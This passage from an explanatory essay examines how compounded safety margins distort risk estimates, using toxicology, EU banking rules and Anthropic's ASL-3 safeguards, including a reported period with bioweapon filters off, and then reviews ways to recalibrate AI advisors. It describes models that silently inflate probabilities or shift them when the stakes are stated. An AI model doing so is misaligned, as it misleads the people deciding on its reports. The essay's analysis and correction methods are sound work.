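| Other concerns, by expert judgment | Usually less than 10 |

If 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight has no effect on rats, the first two factors reduce the safe dose to 1 milligram per kilogram. Additional factors of 3 for a short study and 3 for missing data would reduce it to 0.11.

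Each factor covers a different source of error, but it is less clear that anyone chose their combined size. Suppose each of four factors is large enough for 95% of chemicals, and the gaps are independent and similar in size. By the formula for compounded margins in regulation, the product would then be large enough for about 99.95%. Somebody may want that much protection, but it comes from multiplying four factors that were chosen separately.

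The total can also be too small. Clausen and Cantwell give an invented example in which the highest harmless dose for rats is between 2 and 7.3 milligrams, and people are between 0.22 and 13 times as sensitive as rats. That puts the highest harmless dose for people anywhere from about 0.15 to 33 milligrams. If the study's estimate for rats was 4 milligrams, the standard factor of 10 gives 0.4, which could still be harmful because it is above the bottom of that range. They also dispute the common view that a factor should shrink as knowledge improves, because a new study might show that people are far more than ten times as sensitive.

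The starting dose and the factors remain visible, so anyone can redo the calculation. But toxicologists don't provide a probability of harm. They describe the result as a dose unlikely to put people at appreciable risk, and Clausen and Cantwell ask whether "unlikely" means one in two, one in a thousand or one in a million. A regulator who halves the dose to be safe can't tell how much safety that adds, or how much there was before.

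Clausen and Cantwell also doubt that we can cleanly separate factors that estimate a risk from factors that reduce it. They argue that if each factor is justified, so is multiplying them all into one. The arithmetic is right, but the single factor is less useful to the next person in the chain. A regulator who sees only "divided by 900" can't tell whether the 900 already includes an allowance for how bad the harm would be.

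### The banking margin of conservatism

European banking rules separate the estimate from the caution more carefully. Many banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, and the result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold against losses. EU law requires them to correct any known bias, then add a margin that reflects the likely size of the remaining errors. The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017) give the detailed instructions.

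The bank starts by fixing what it can. If some old records are missing, for example, it might fill them in with the most probable values. These corrections can raise or lower the estimate, and the result must be a best estimate. The bank then adds a "margin of conservatism" made up of three parts:

- **A:** an allowance for flaws in the data or methods;
- **B:** an allowance for changes that the data don't reflect, such as looser lending standards or a new bankruptcy law;
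- **C:** an allowance for ordinary statistical error.

A bank must put each flaw under either A or B, and may count it there only to the extent that C doesn't already cover it. The bank reports the three parts separately, and can reduce A and B, eventually to zero, as it fixes the underlying problems. C must always be above zero, because fixing flaws doesn't remove statistical error.

Suppose a bank's best estimate is a 2% chance of default and the three parts of the margin add 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. The bank uses 2.6% to calculate its capital. The EBA allows it to use 2% for internal purposes, such as deciding whom to lend to, if that is more appropriate. A loan officer with her own threshold for refusing a loan can therefore apply it to the 2% rather than the 2.6%.

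Adding the three parts is itself a cautious choice. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the combined margin would be

√(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.37 percentage points

instead of 0.6. The EBA expects that the three parts will generally not overlap, but says that it would still be wrong to treat them as independent, because correcting a flaw in the data can affect the statistical error. It chose a simple sum so that all banks would do the same thing. The sum would be exactly right only if the three errors always rose and fell together. It may be too high, but at least the EBA chose it openly and the banks know how it works.

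The EBA also tells banks to leave precautionary downgrades out of their default rates. A bank may move a borrower to a riskier grade because the borrower's file is out of date. Many of these borrowers are sound, so counting them in the riskier grade's default rate would lower it, and the bank would underestimate the risk of the borrowers who really belong in that grade.

The scheme has not entirely prevented double counting. EBA (2026), the agency's February discussion paper on simplifying the rules, considers an optional simpler method for A and B where working out the parts separately "is complex or risks double counting". It also proposes standardising C, because banks calculate it in very different ways and some methods give overly cautious results when a bank has seen few defaults. These ideas were preliminary and open for comment until 10 May. A single standard allowance would make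 overlaps less likely, but it would also be harder to reduce when a bank fixed one particular flaw.

The law and the EBA determine what goes into the margin and how to add it up, each bank calculates the amounts, and supervisors can challenge the result. Nobody prescribes the total, so this is weaker than a building code: two banks with the same customers can end up with different totals. But the best estimate stays visible throughout, which an AI advisor rarely offers.

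### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how to release its AI model Claude Opus 4 before it knew how dangerous the model was. Under the company's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model needs stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), once it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To leave a margin, the policy allows ordinary protections only if a model's abilities are "sufficiently far away" from that threshold.

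Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on tests related to such weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could no longer rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, so it applied them while it continued its assessment. It did rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

Anthropic applied this caution when it decided to add the protections, without overstating its finding about the model. It announced that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections and might remove them if it did not. Had it announced that the model was over the threshold, governments might have added their own caution to a finding that already contained some. However, Anthropic itself decides how much caution to apply in total. It published no probability that the model was over the threshold, so outsiders can't work out how much worse it considered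 leaving out needed protections than adding unnecessary ones.

The gap below the threshold adds another layer of caution, but its size is hard to know. An early version of the policy called for a sixfold buffer, meant to give warning before a larger model reached a dangerous level. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, so the actual buffer may have been much larger or smaller than sixfold.

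ASL-3 has several layers. Classifiers (models that screen the questions and answers) block a narrow range of information about weapons during the conversation. Slower monitoring systems review conversations afterwards with more computing power, and Anthropic pays outside researchers to find ways round the defences. Because the slower systems can't block an answer, they can catch what the classifiers missed without causing more legitimate questions to be refused. This avoids the rise to 19% in the example with two checks, where either could stop the action. To address false alarms from the classifiers, Anthropic offers exemptions to organisations it has vetted.

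Layers of caution add up to the intended total only if all of them are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the filters had been off for these chats for eleven months. If a filter and a monitor each missed 10% of dangerous requests, and their errors were independent, switching off the filter would raise the share that got through from 1% to 10%. People who trust the other layers to catch a problem may also take longer to notice that one layer is off.

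Anthropic had expected its thresholds to help persuade other companies and governments to act. Its review of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge. Those results undermine the argument that the risk is low, but they don't show that it is high. The company took precautions, but its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for action by others. Outsiders had good reason to be unconvinced, because a precaution taken when a danger can't be ruled out is poor evidence that the danger is real. Overstating the evidence might have been more persuasive at the time, but it would have given governments reason to discount the next warning.

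Anthropic has since continued to keep its findings separate from its actions. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway because that judgment was becoming harder to make with confidence. Anthropic also writes that it treats Claude Opus 5 as having the lower of two levels of ability related to chemical and biological weapons. "Treats as" describes the safeguards, so a journalist who reported that the model has the ability would be presenting a precaution as an estimate of what the model can do.

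Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes the same approach applied to users. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with different levels of safeguards, and the version for general use has extra restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic can therefore be more cautious with the public than with selected users without claiming that the model is more dangerous in one group's hands than its tests suggest.

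Outside reviewers could be an independent layer if they have information of their own. MCNAIR published a review, based on the public evidence, of Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 is below the higher weapons threshold. A reviewer who sees only that evidence can find mistakes in the reasoning but will probably miss whatever the company's tests missed. In some circumstances, the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers with nearly complete access to the company's risk reports, which should make their errors less like the company's own.

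### The best case for a cautious advisor

None of these examples justifies an advisor raising its probabilities without telling its users. The best arguments for doing so are that users may not react strongly enough, that the advisor doesn't know their thresholds, and that some harms are irreversible.

People give advice too little weight, and staff who have seen many false alarms may ignore a real one. But someone who underweights an advisor's warnings will also underweight its reassurance. Suppose a nurse thinks two callers each have a 10% risk. The advisor has evidence that should triple the odds for one caller and cut them to a third for the other, so their risks should be 25% and 3.6%. If the nurse gives this evidence half its proper weight on the log-odds scale, she ends up at 16% and 6%. To correct her, the advisor would have to exaggerate in both directions. If it raised both numbers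 instead, her estimate would improve for the caller in danger but get worse for the other.

The argument from unknown thresholds doesn't apply to an advisor that gives a probability, because it doesn't need to know anyone's threshold. If the advisor says the risk is 7%, a person with a cost ratio of 5 will wait and a person with a ratio of 20 will act, and both will be right by their own standards. A number inflated past the first person's threshold would lead them to act when, by those standards, they should wait.

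If the advisor can only say "go to hospital" or "stay at home", somebody has to choose a cost ratio for the users. Suppose half of them have a ratio of 5 and half have a ratio of 20, and a needless trip is equally costly to everyone. The expected cost of waiting is the probability times the average ratio, 12.5, so the advisor should recommend hospital when the risk is above

1 / (1 + 12.5) = 7.4%

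This is a good argument for a cautious recommendation, and the strongest case for a cautious advisor. A person at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain may have no threshold of their own and may do whatever it suggests. Nobody will then allow for the harm of a missed emergency unless the chatbot's developers do. But the argument only supports recommending hospital even when the probability of an emergency is low. It doesn't support overstating that probability. It also fails if the recommendation goes to a nurse who treats "go to hospital" as one more piece of evidence and then adds her own caution.

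Irreversibility is a reason to make the cost ratio large, because a death is far worse than a wasted afternoon. A precaution that can be undone has a further benefit. Suppose a needless admission costs 1, a miss costs 10, and keeping a patient under observation costs 0.2 and always reveals whether there is an emergency. By the earlier formula for deferring a decision, observation is the best choice whenever the risk is between 2% and 80%. A patient with a 3% risk should therefore stay for observation, even though that risk is well below the 9.1% threshold for admission.

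Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was similar, since the company could relax the protections if they proved unnecessary, but nobody could undo an attack. That is a reason to act on a small probability, but not to report a larger one. Overstating the risk could also do harm. If the advisor raised the 3% patient's risk to 85%, the nurse would admit the patient immediately and skip the observation that would have shown that admission was unnecessary.

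### Inductive risk

A more fundamental objection to separating probabilities from stakes is that nobody can do it completely. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid weighing it. Evidence never proves a scientific claim beyond all doubt, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

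When toxicologists call a dose safe, they mean it is unlikely to put people at appreciable risk. They can't say that without deciding what counts as "unlikely" and "appreciable", and those decisions depend on how much the harm matters. The same is true of an advisor that labels a patient "high risk" or "safe to stay at home".

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject claims. They can report how probable a claim is and let other people decide what to do. He pointed out that a single claim may be relevant to many decisions, and being wrong would have different consequences in each, so the scientist has no single set of consequences to weigh. No single amount of caution would suit a nurse using an advisor's 12% estimate to decide about one patient, a manager using it to plan next week's beds and a researcher using it to choose whom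 to invite to a trial.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 12%, a scientist must accept the claim that the probability is 12%. That claim could also be wrong, so the scientist must again decide whether the evidence for it is good enough.

This rejoinder is right that reporting a probability is a choice, but it doesn't follow that the choice should be cautious. Suppose the evidence leaves an advisor undecided between a 4% risk and a 10% risk, which it considers equally likely. For a nurse with a cost ratio of 10, the expected cost of waiting is

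½ × 0.04 × 10 + ½ × 0.10 × 10 = 0.7

and the expected cost of sending the patient in is 0.93. These are exactly the costs for a patient with a 7% risk. Expected cost rises in a straight line with the probability, so the average is the right number to report to her whatever her cost ratio is. An advisor that reported 10% to be safe would cause her to send the patient in, at an extra expected cost of 0.23.

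The argument assumes that the advisor can say how likely each possibility is. Chris Whipple, in the National Academies chapter on uncertainty, warns that assessors sometimes have no reasonable way to do this for rival scientific assumptions. Jeffrey's reply is much weaker in such cases, because the evidence may not favor any one probability over several others. Even so, Whipple argues that systematically choosing the assumptions that give the highest risk does not protect people's health in most situations. A hospital also has less need for such assumptions, because it can check its advisor against patients' outcomes.

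In 2000, Heather Douglas made a stronger version of Rudner's argument by applying it to the evidence itself. One of her examples was a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Each pathologist had to decide whether to count borderline slides as tumours. Counting them reduced the chance of overlooking a danger but raised the chance of a false alarm. These decisions shaped the data that any later probability was calculated from.

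An advisor's training data contain the same kind of decision, and a calibration test may not detect it. Suppose that of 100 patients to whom the advisor gives a 12% risk, 6 had a clear emergency and 6 spent a night in hospital as a precaution. If the developers counted both groups as emergencies, the advisor is calibrated. If they should have counted only the clear emergencies, *k* is 2.1. The nurse probably based her cost ratio of 10 on the heart attacks she is afraid of missing. Applying it to the broader definition counts a missed night of observation as equally bad. If missing such a night does no harm, waiting has an expected cost of 0.6 for each of these patients, compared with 0.94 for sending them in. The 12% figure would lead her to send them in when waiting is better, even though it matches the hospital's records.

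Douglas is therefore right that consequences can affect a probability before anyone deliberately adjusts it. In this example, the developers could remove most of the problem by reporting 6% for a clear emergency and 6% for a precautionary stay, so that the nurse could weigh the consequences of each separately. Somebody would still have to classify some borderline cases.

People can also reasonably collect more evidence about risks with worse consequences. Anthropic made biological weapons a major early focus of its testing because of the potential consequences of an attack. A hospital might likewise check its advisor's estimates for heart attacks more thoroughly than those for sprained ankles. More testing makes an estimate more accurate and can lower it as well as raise it, unlike a policy of raising every doubtful estimate.

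## How to keep costs out of the probability

A hospital that finds its advisor overstating risk can fix the problem without replacing the advisor. The quickest fix is to correct each number after the advisor reports it. If that isn't practical, the hospital can adjust its threshold to allow for the error. Developers can go further and train the model to leave costs out of its estimates, but users still need to know what the numbers mean.

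### Correcting the number

If the advisor multiplies everyone's odds by the same *k*, dividing by *k* recovers the original estimate. Statisticians usually work with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction:

log(corrected odds) = log(reported odds) − log *k*

Suppose *k* is 10 and the advisor reports a 39% risk. The reported odds are 0.39 / 0.61 = 0.64, and their natural logarithm is −0.45. Subtracting the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.30, gives −2.75. This corresponds to odds of 0.064, or a risk of 6%.

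Developers can sometimes calculate *k* from how they built the model. If they kept every training case with the condition but only a random tenth of the others, *k* should be 10. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) point out in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* that this calculation ignores errors the model makes for other reasons, so it may not work well in practice.

The alternative is to estimate the correction from patients' outcomes. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits a line with an intercept *a* and a slope *b*. In its most useful form, the line is

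log(corrected odds) = *a* + *b* × log(reported odds)

If the slope is 1, the inflation is constant and *a* equals −log *k*. Some versions put the reported probability itself on the right-hand side instead of its log odds. Phelps and colleagues prove that those versions can't properly correct a model whose only fault is a constant *k*.

*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the inflation was nearly constant. A Taiwanese hospital uses the paper's system to estimate which patients will develop type 2 diabetes within a year. The language model's raw estimates averaged 21.3%, but only 6.0% of patients developed the disease. Among patients with a raw estimate of 50% or more, only 16% did. The fitted slope was 1.005 and the intercept was −1.57, so *k* was about 4.8.

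After the correction, the patients the system rated as high risk had an average estimate of 11.5%, and 11.7% of them developed diabetes. For the low-risk group, the figures were 2.4% and 2.2%. This check covered 4,982 patients, apparently including some whose records the researchers had used to fit the correction, so it may make the estimates look slightly more accurate than they are. The researchers have not yet checked whether the estimates are equally accurate for men and women. But the correction worked even though nobody had to find out why the model overstated the risk.

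### When the inflation is uneven

Correcting every forecast by a single value of *k* can make accurate ones wrong if the advisor inflates only some risks. The Weather Channel's early same-day forecasts overstated the odds of rain about 4.3-fold when they gave a 20% chance, but were accurate between 40% and 90%. Dividing all the odds by 4.3 would have fixed the 20% forecasts but turned a correct 60% into 26%.

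Adding a slope helps only partly, because it distorts some forecasts that were already correct. A line that corrects the 20% forecasts and leaves the 60% forecasts alone has a slope of about 1.8, and it turns a correct 80% into 90% and a correct 40% into 26%. The channel would have needed a curve instead. One option is isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps that can only go up. Another is the smooth curve that Phelps and colleagues recommend when there is no good reason to expect a straight line.

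Flexible curves need more data than simple ones. In *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of cancer survival models, Platt scaling improved all three models that the researchers tried to correct. Isotonic regression, which is more flexible, didn't help, probably because it fitted random variation in a sample of only about 360 patients. *Pinocchio* (2026) tests a tool that estimates whether a language model's answers are right. A straight line fitted to about 100 labelled examples cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 27 percentage points to 5, while isotonic regression cut it to 8.

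Similar corrections work on probabilities that language models state in words. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the calibration error of four ordinary models by a factor of 5 to 11 and left their ranking almost unchanged. The paper does not present this as ready for use, because the scaling requires known outcomes from the same subject area.

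Those outcomes also have to be local. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) tested models that predict which students are at risk. After Platt scaling, the predictions were still too high in another course where far fewer students were at risk. A hospital that borrows a correction from a hospital with sicker patients could have the same problem.

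If the inflation differs between conditions, each condition needs its own correction. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) does this by fitting a separate intercept and slope for each group of diagnoses. In the earlier example of two waiting patients, the advisor doubled the odds of heart attacks but not of sepsis, so a patient with a 10% risk of a heart attack went ahead of one with a 15% risk of sepsis. Correcting only the heart attack estimates would restore the right order. Any single correction curve applied to all patients would leave the order unchanged.

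Hospitals usually learn what happened to the patients they admitted, but often not to those they sent home. If the nurse keeps everyone with a reported risk below 9.1% at home and nobody follows them up, the hospital can't tell whether the low estimates are right. It would need to phone a sample of those patients or check other hospitals' records.

A correction can also go out of date. Suppose the supplier removes the tenfold inflation in an update but doesn't tell the hospital, which keeps dividing the odds by 10. A patient with a true risk of 39% would then appear to have a risk of 6%, and the nurse would keep him at home.

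### Choosing the threshold from local cases

In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues propose that a hospital leave the advisor's risk estimates unchanged and adjust the threshold for acting on them. Clinicians choose a cost ratio and review a modest sample of local cases to establish which patients needed emergency care. A program then tries every threshold on the advisor's estimates and picks the one with the lowest total cost.

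The earlier example of 1,000 callers shows how this works when *k* is 10 and the nurse's cost ratio is also 10:

| Callers | True risk | Reported risk | Decision at 9.1% | Decision at the fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2% | 16.9% | Send | Wait |
| 200 | 5% | 34.5% | Send | Wait |
| 80 | 20% | 71.4% | Send | Send |
| 20 | 60% | 93.8% | Send | Send |

Any threshold between 34.5% and 71.4% gives the best result, reducing the total cost from 948 to 312, the same as with a calibrated advisor. In general, if the inflation is constant, the right threshold on the reported odds is *k*/*r*, which here is 1, or a probability of 50%. With these inflated probabilities, a 50% threshold is right for a hospital that considers a miss 10 times as bad as a false alarm, although with calibrated probabilities it would imply that the two are equally bad.

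This method needs less information from the data than a full correction, because the hospital only has to find one point on the curve. It works even if the inflation is uneven, as long as a higher reported risk still means a higher true risk. Yamin and colleagues add that the hospital has to refit the threshold from time to time unless the relationship between the estimates and the outcomes stays stable. They chose and tested their thresholds on the same written cases, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results on new patients.

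The fitted threshold corrects the decision but doesn't recalibrate the probabilities. The screen still shows a 34.5% risk for a caller whose true risk is 5%. A nurse who sees that number beside a recommendation to wait may think the recommendation is reckless and send the caller in. A doctor who reads it later in the patient's notes may order tests. Both can still count the cost of a miss a second time, because only the software's threshold compensates for the inflated probabilities.

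Hiding the number would prevent some of this, and the loan specialists in the earlier trial did better with a plain yes or no. But a nurse who learns that the chest pain began after the patient lifted a heavy box needs a probability she can revise. A threshold fitted for one cost ratio also won't work for a colleague with a different ratio, who would have to fit a new one. If the probabilities were calibrated, the colleague could calculate the new threshold in a few seconds.

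Someone who fits a threshold without first choosing a cost ratio can adopt one by accident. Shueh and colleagues set the Taiwanese hospital's threshold for high risk at 5.6% because it gave the highest total when they added the share of future diabetes cases caught to the share of other patients correctly cleared. Among 1,000 patients, about 60 will develop diabetes and 940 will not, so missing one case lowers the total as much as 940 / 60, or about 16, false alarms. The hospital has in effect adopted a cost ratio of about 16 because of how rare the disease is. As with balanced training data, the ratio would be higher for a rarer disease even if that disease were less serious.

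Yamin and colleagues suggest applying the threshold either by stating the cost ratio in the prompt or by having ordinary software compare the model's probability with a fixed number. The second is safer if anyone will read the probability, because the model can estimate the risk without being told the costs.

### Training the model to hold its estimate still

Some models give a different probability when the prompt includes the stakes. In October 2026 Yamin and colleagues reported trying to train six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families not to do this. The largest had 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than leading models are thought to have.

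The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures. They first asked each model for the probability of the event without mentioning any decision, and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they gave the same evidence, said how bad each kind of error would be, and asked for both the probability and a choice. A miss was five or ten times as bad as a false alarm, equally bad, or one-fifth or one-tenth as bad. They also described each choice in eight ways, such as buying insurance, placing a bet or taking a flat fee instead of a chance of a larger one.

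This made 40 versions of each case. The researchers used every version twice, which gave 16,000 decision prompts for each model and style of prompting. A perfectly consistent model should have given the same probability in all 40 versions of a case. In practice, a model's answers vary a little even when the prompt is identical, so the researchers measured that variation and removed it:

excess shift = √(average shift² − shift expected from random variation²)

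If a model's probability moved by 0.25 on average and random variation alone would produce 0.15, the excess shift would be 0.20.

The excess shift of 0.16 to 0.24 mentioned earlier occurred when the models had to answer immediately. When they could reason first, with or without a worked example, the shift ranged from 0.10 to 0.27, so reasoning did not reliably fix the problem. When answering immediately, the models also chose the wrong action for their own stated probability in a quarter to a half of cases.

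The researchers then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples that paired the model's own original probability with the action that followed from it under the stated costs. After training on short answers without reasoning, the excess shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. The improvement carried over well to new ways of describing the choice, which raised the shift by at most 0.02. It carried over less well to new subjects. On five datasets that the researchers had kept out of the training, the shift was two to three times as large as on familiar ones.

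A hospital would therefore want the training to include examples from its own field. Even then, the remaining shift could matter for small risks. If a 5% risk rose by 2 percentage points, *k* would be 1.4, compared with 3.9 if it rose by 12. Both shifts are averages across probabilities of every size, so the shift for a 5% risk may be smaller than either.

The size of the shifts doesn't show that the models were being cautious. A cautious model would have raised its probabilities when misses were costly and lowered them when false alarms were. The models might have done that, or the extra information might have confused them. The researchers plan to release all the models' answers, which would let anyone check which way the probabilities moved.

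The training also preserves whatever errors the model started with. The researchers trained the model toward its own probabilities rather than actual outcomes, because they wanted to teach consistency. A model that put a 6% risk at 12% would learn to keep reporting 12%. This consistency is still useful to a hospital, because a correction fitted to outcomes works only if the inflation stays the same when the prompt is reworded.

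Yamin and colleagues did not test larger or closed models, and the strongest models may not need this training. In the earlier experiments by Smolin and Wilder, GPT-5.6 Terra kept close to the instructed threshold whether the prompt stated it as a probability or as a pair of costs. If mentioning costs had raised the probability it was acting on, it should have acted too early when the prompt stated costs. This evidence is indirect because Smolin and Wilder didn't ask for a new probability after stating the costs, but it suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve.

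In another part of the October study, the researchers replaced one or both costs in half of the prompts with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Before training, models that answered immediately correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training on short answers, they did so in 85% to nearly 100%. An advisor with this skill could give the nurse a probability and say that it can't recommend an action until someone tells it how bad each error is, instead of silently assuming a cost ratio.

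### Training on outcomes

Developers can also train a model on what happened to patients. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with language models that read hospital notes. For each patient, they found the most similar patients in the training data and calculated the share who had an outcome such as death. Their method then moves the model's estimate towards that share, most strongly when the similar patients had mixed outcomes.

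For deaths within seven days, the method lowered the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome from 0.032 to 0.015 and raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.89. The error also fell on the other four tasks, but the researchers don't report how much of the error came from overestimating risk. They trained both their model and the comparison model with extra weight on one of the two outcomes. Such weights distort probabilities, so part of the gain may come from correcting that distortion. Leaving out the weights would be a simpler way to start.

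### Caution as a setting

Another approach accepts some caution in the model but lets the user choose how much. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model that takes its level of risk aversion as an input, *α*. This is the fraction of the model's answers, starting from the worst, that counts towards its score. If *α* is 0.2 and the model writes ten answers to a question, its score is the average of the worst two. A low *α* therefore teaches the model to avoid rare disasters, while an *α* near 1 teaches it to do well on average.

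The model did nearly as well as separate models trained for each setting. On a test of harmful answers with *α* at 0.2, where higher scores are better, it scored 8.54, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only for that setting. An untrained model told the setting in its prompt scored 0.98. The main experiments used a tiny model with 70 million parameters. The tasks were to avoid harmful or toxic text and to write positive film reviews, none of which involved estimating a probability.

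A hospital could see such a setting in an advisor and turn it down, which is a clear advantage over hidden caution. But the setting would still be a risk if it affected the probability. A nurse with a cost ratio of 10 who received estimates from an advisor set to "very cautious" would be in the same position as before, unless the screen showed the setting and she knew how to reverse its effect. Yamin and colleagues train the model to keep the stakes out of its estimate, while Liu and colleagues build an attitude to risk into everything the model writes. A caution setting should change only the recommendation, not the probability.

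### Agreeing on what the number means

None of these methods helps much if the people using the advisor disagree about what its number means. Suppose the nurse thinks it is a best estimate, the supplier thinks it is a safe upper figure, and the hospital's managers think each nurse may add her own margin. All three could act sensibly on their own understanding and still produce an effective cost ratio of 100.

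The main number should be a best estimate, with a range beside it. If the supplier wants to add a margin, it should show it separately and give the reason, as European banks do when they report their estimates of default. For example, the screen might show a best estimate of 6% and a margin of 4 points because the advisor has seen few patients over 85. A nurse who sends patients to hospital when the risk is above 9.1% would keep this patient at home at 6% but send him in at 10%. She needs to know which figure to use, and that depends on whether the hospital allowed for such patients when it set the threshold.

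One named person should be responsible for that threshold. In an emergency department, this might be the clinical director, who would record the cost ratio, the reason for it and the date of the next review. If the nurses think the advice line misses too many emergencies, they can ask the director to lower the threshold, so nobody has to raise the estimates instead. A nurse who learns something new about a patient should change the probability, not the threshold.

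Naming an owner could also reduce the fear of blame. If the director states in writing that patients below 9.1% should stay at home, and that the hospital will take responsibility for any emergencies the rule misses, a nurse like Carol, who fears for her career, has less reason to use a lower threshold of her own. Nurses have to believe this promise, and they would stop believing it if one of them were disciplined for following the rule.

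### What to ask a supplier

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a standard list of 27 items to report in published studies of medical prediction models. One item covers whether the developers corrected for a rare outcome and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. Another covers whether the model gives a probability or a category and, for a category, how the developers chose the thresholds. The list is a guide to reporting and doesn't measure how good a model is. It has no item on whether stating costs changes a language model's probabilities, and it predates most of the evidence that this can happen.

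A hospital or regulator could ask the supplier for the following:

- the exact event that the probability refers to, including whether a precautionary night in hospital counts;
- a calibration curve for patients like the hospital's own, with enough of them near the threshold, and separate curves for the main conditions;
- any weighting or balancing in the training, and any correction made afterwards;
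- the size of any deliberate margin, the reason for it and a way to switch it off;
- any instructions about the costs of errors in the prompt that the hospital doesn't see;
- the results of a test that changes the stakes and keeps the evidence the same;
- notice before any change to the model, the prompt or the amount of reasoning, with new results for all of the above.

The test with changed stakes could follow the October study, with one improvement. The supplier would ask for each probability several times without mentioning the stakes, again with misses described as ten times as bad as false alarms, and again with the two reversed. It should then report the average change in the log odds with its sign. If the log odds rose by 0.6 when misses were worse, stating the stakes multiplied the odds by about 1.8. If they rose by the same amount when false alarms were worse, the model was reacting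 to the extra text rather than to which error was worse.

This test needs no outcomes, unlike the calibration curve. A small clinic that sees only a few emergencies a year could run it in an afternoon, and so could a regulator whose advisor estimates the risk of a nuclear accident. It would not detect an advisor that overstates danger by the same amount whatever the prompt mentions. If the event is common enough, the clinic's regulator could check for this constant overstatement by requiring the supplier to pool outcomes from all its customers. A hundred small clinics with four emergencies each have enough outcomes together for a calibration curve.
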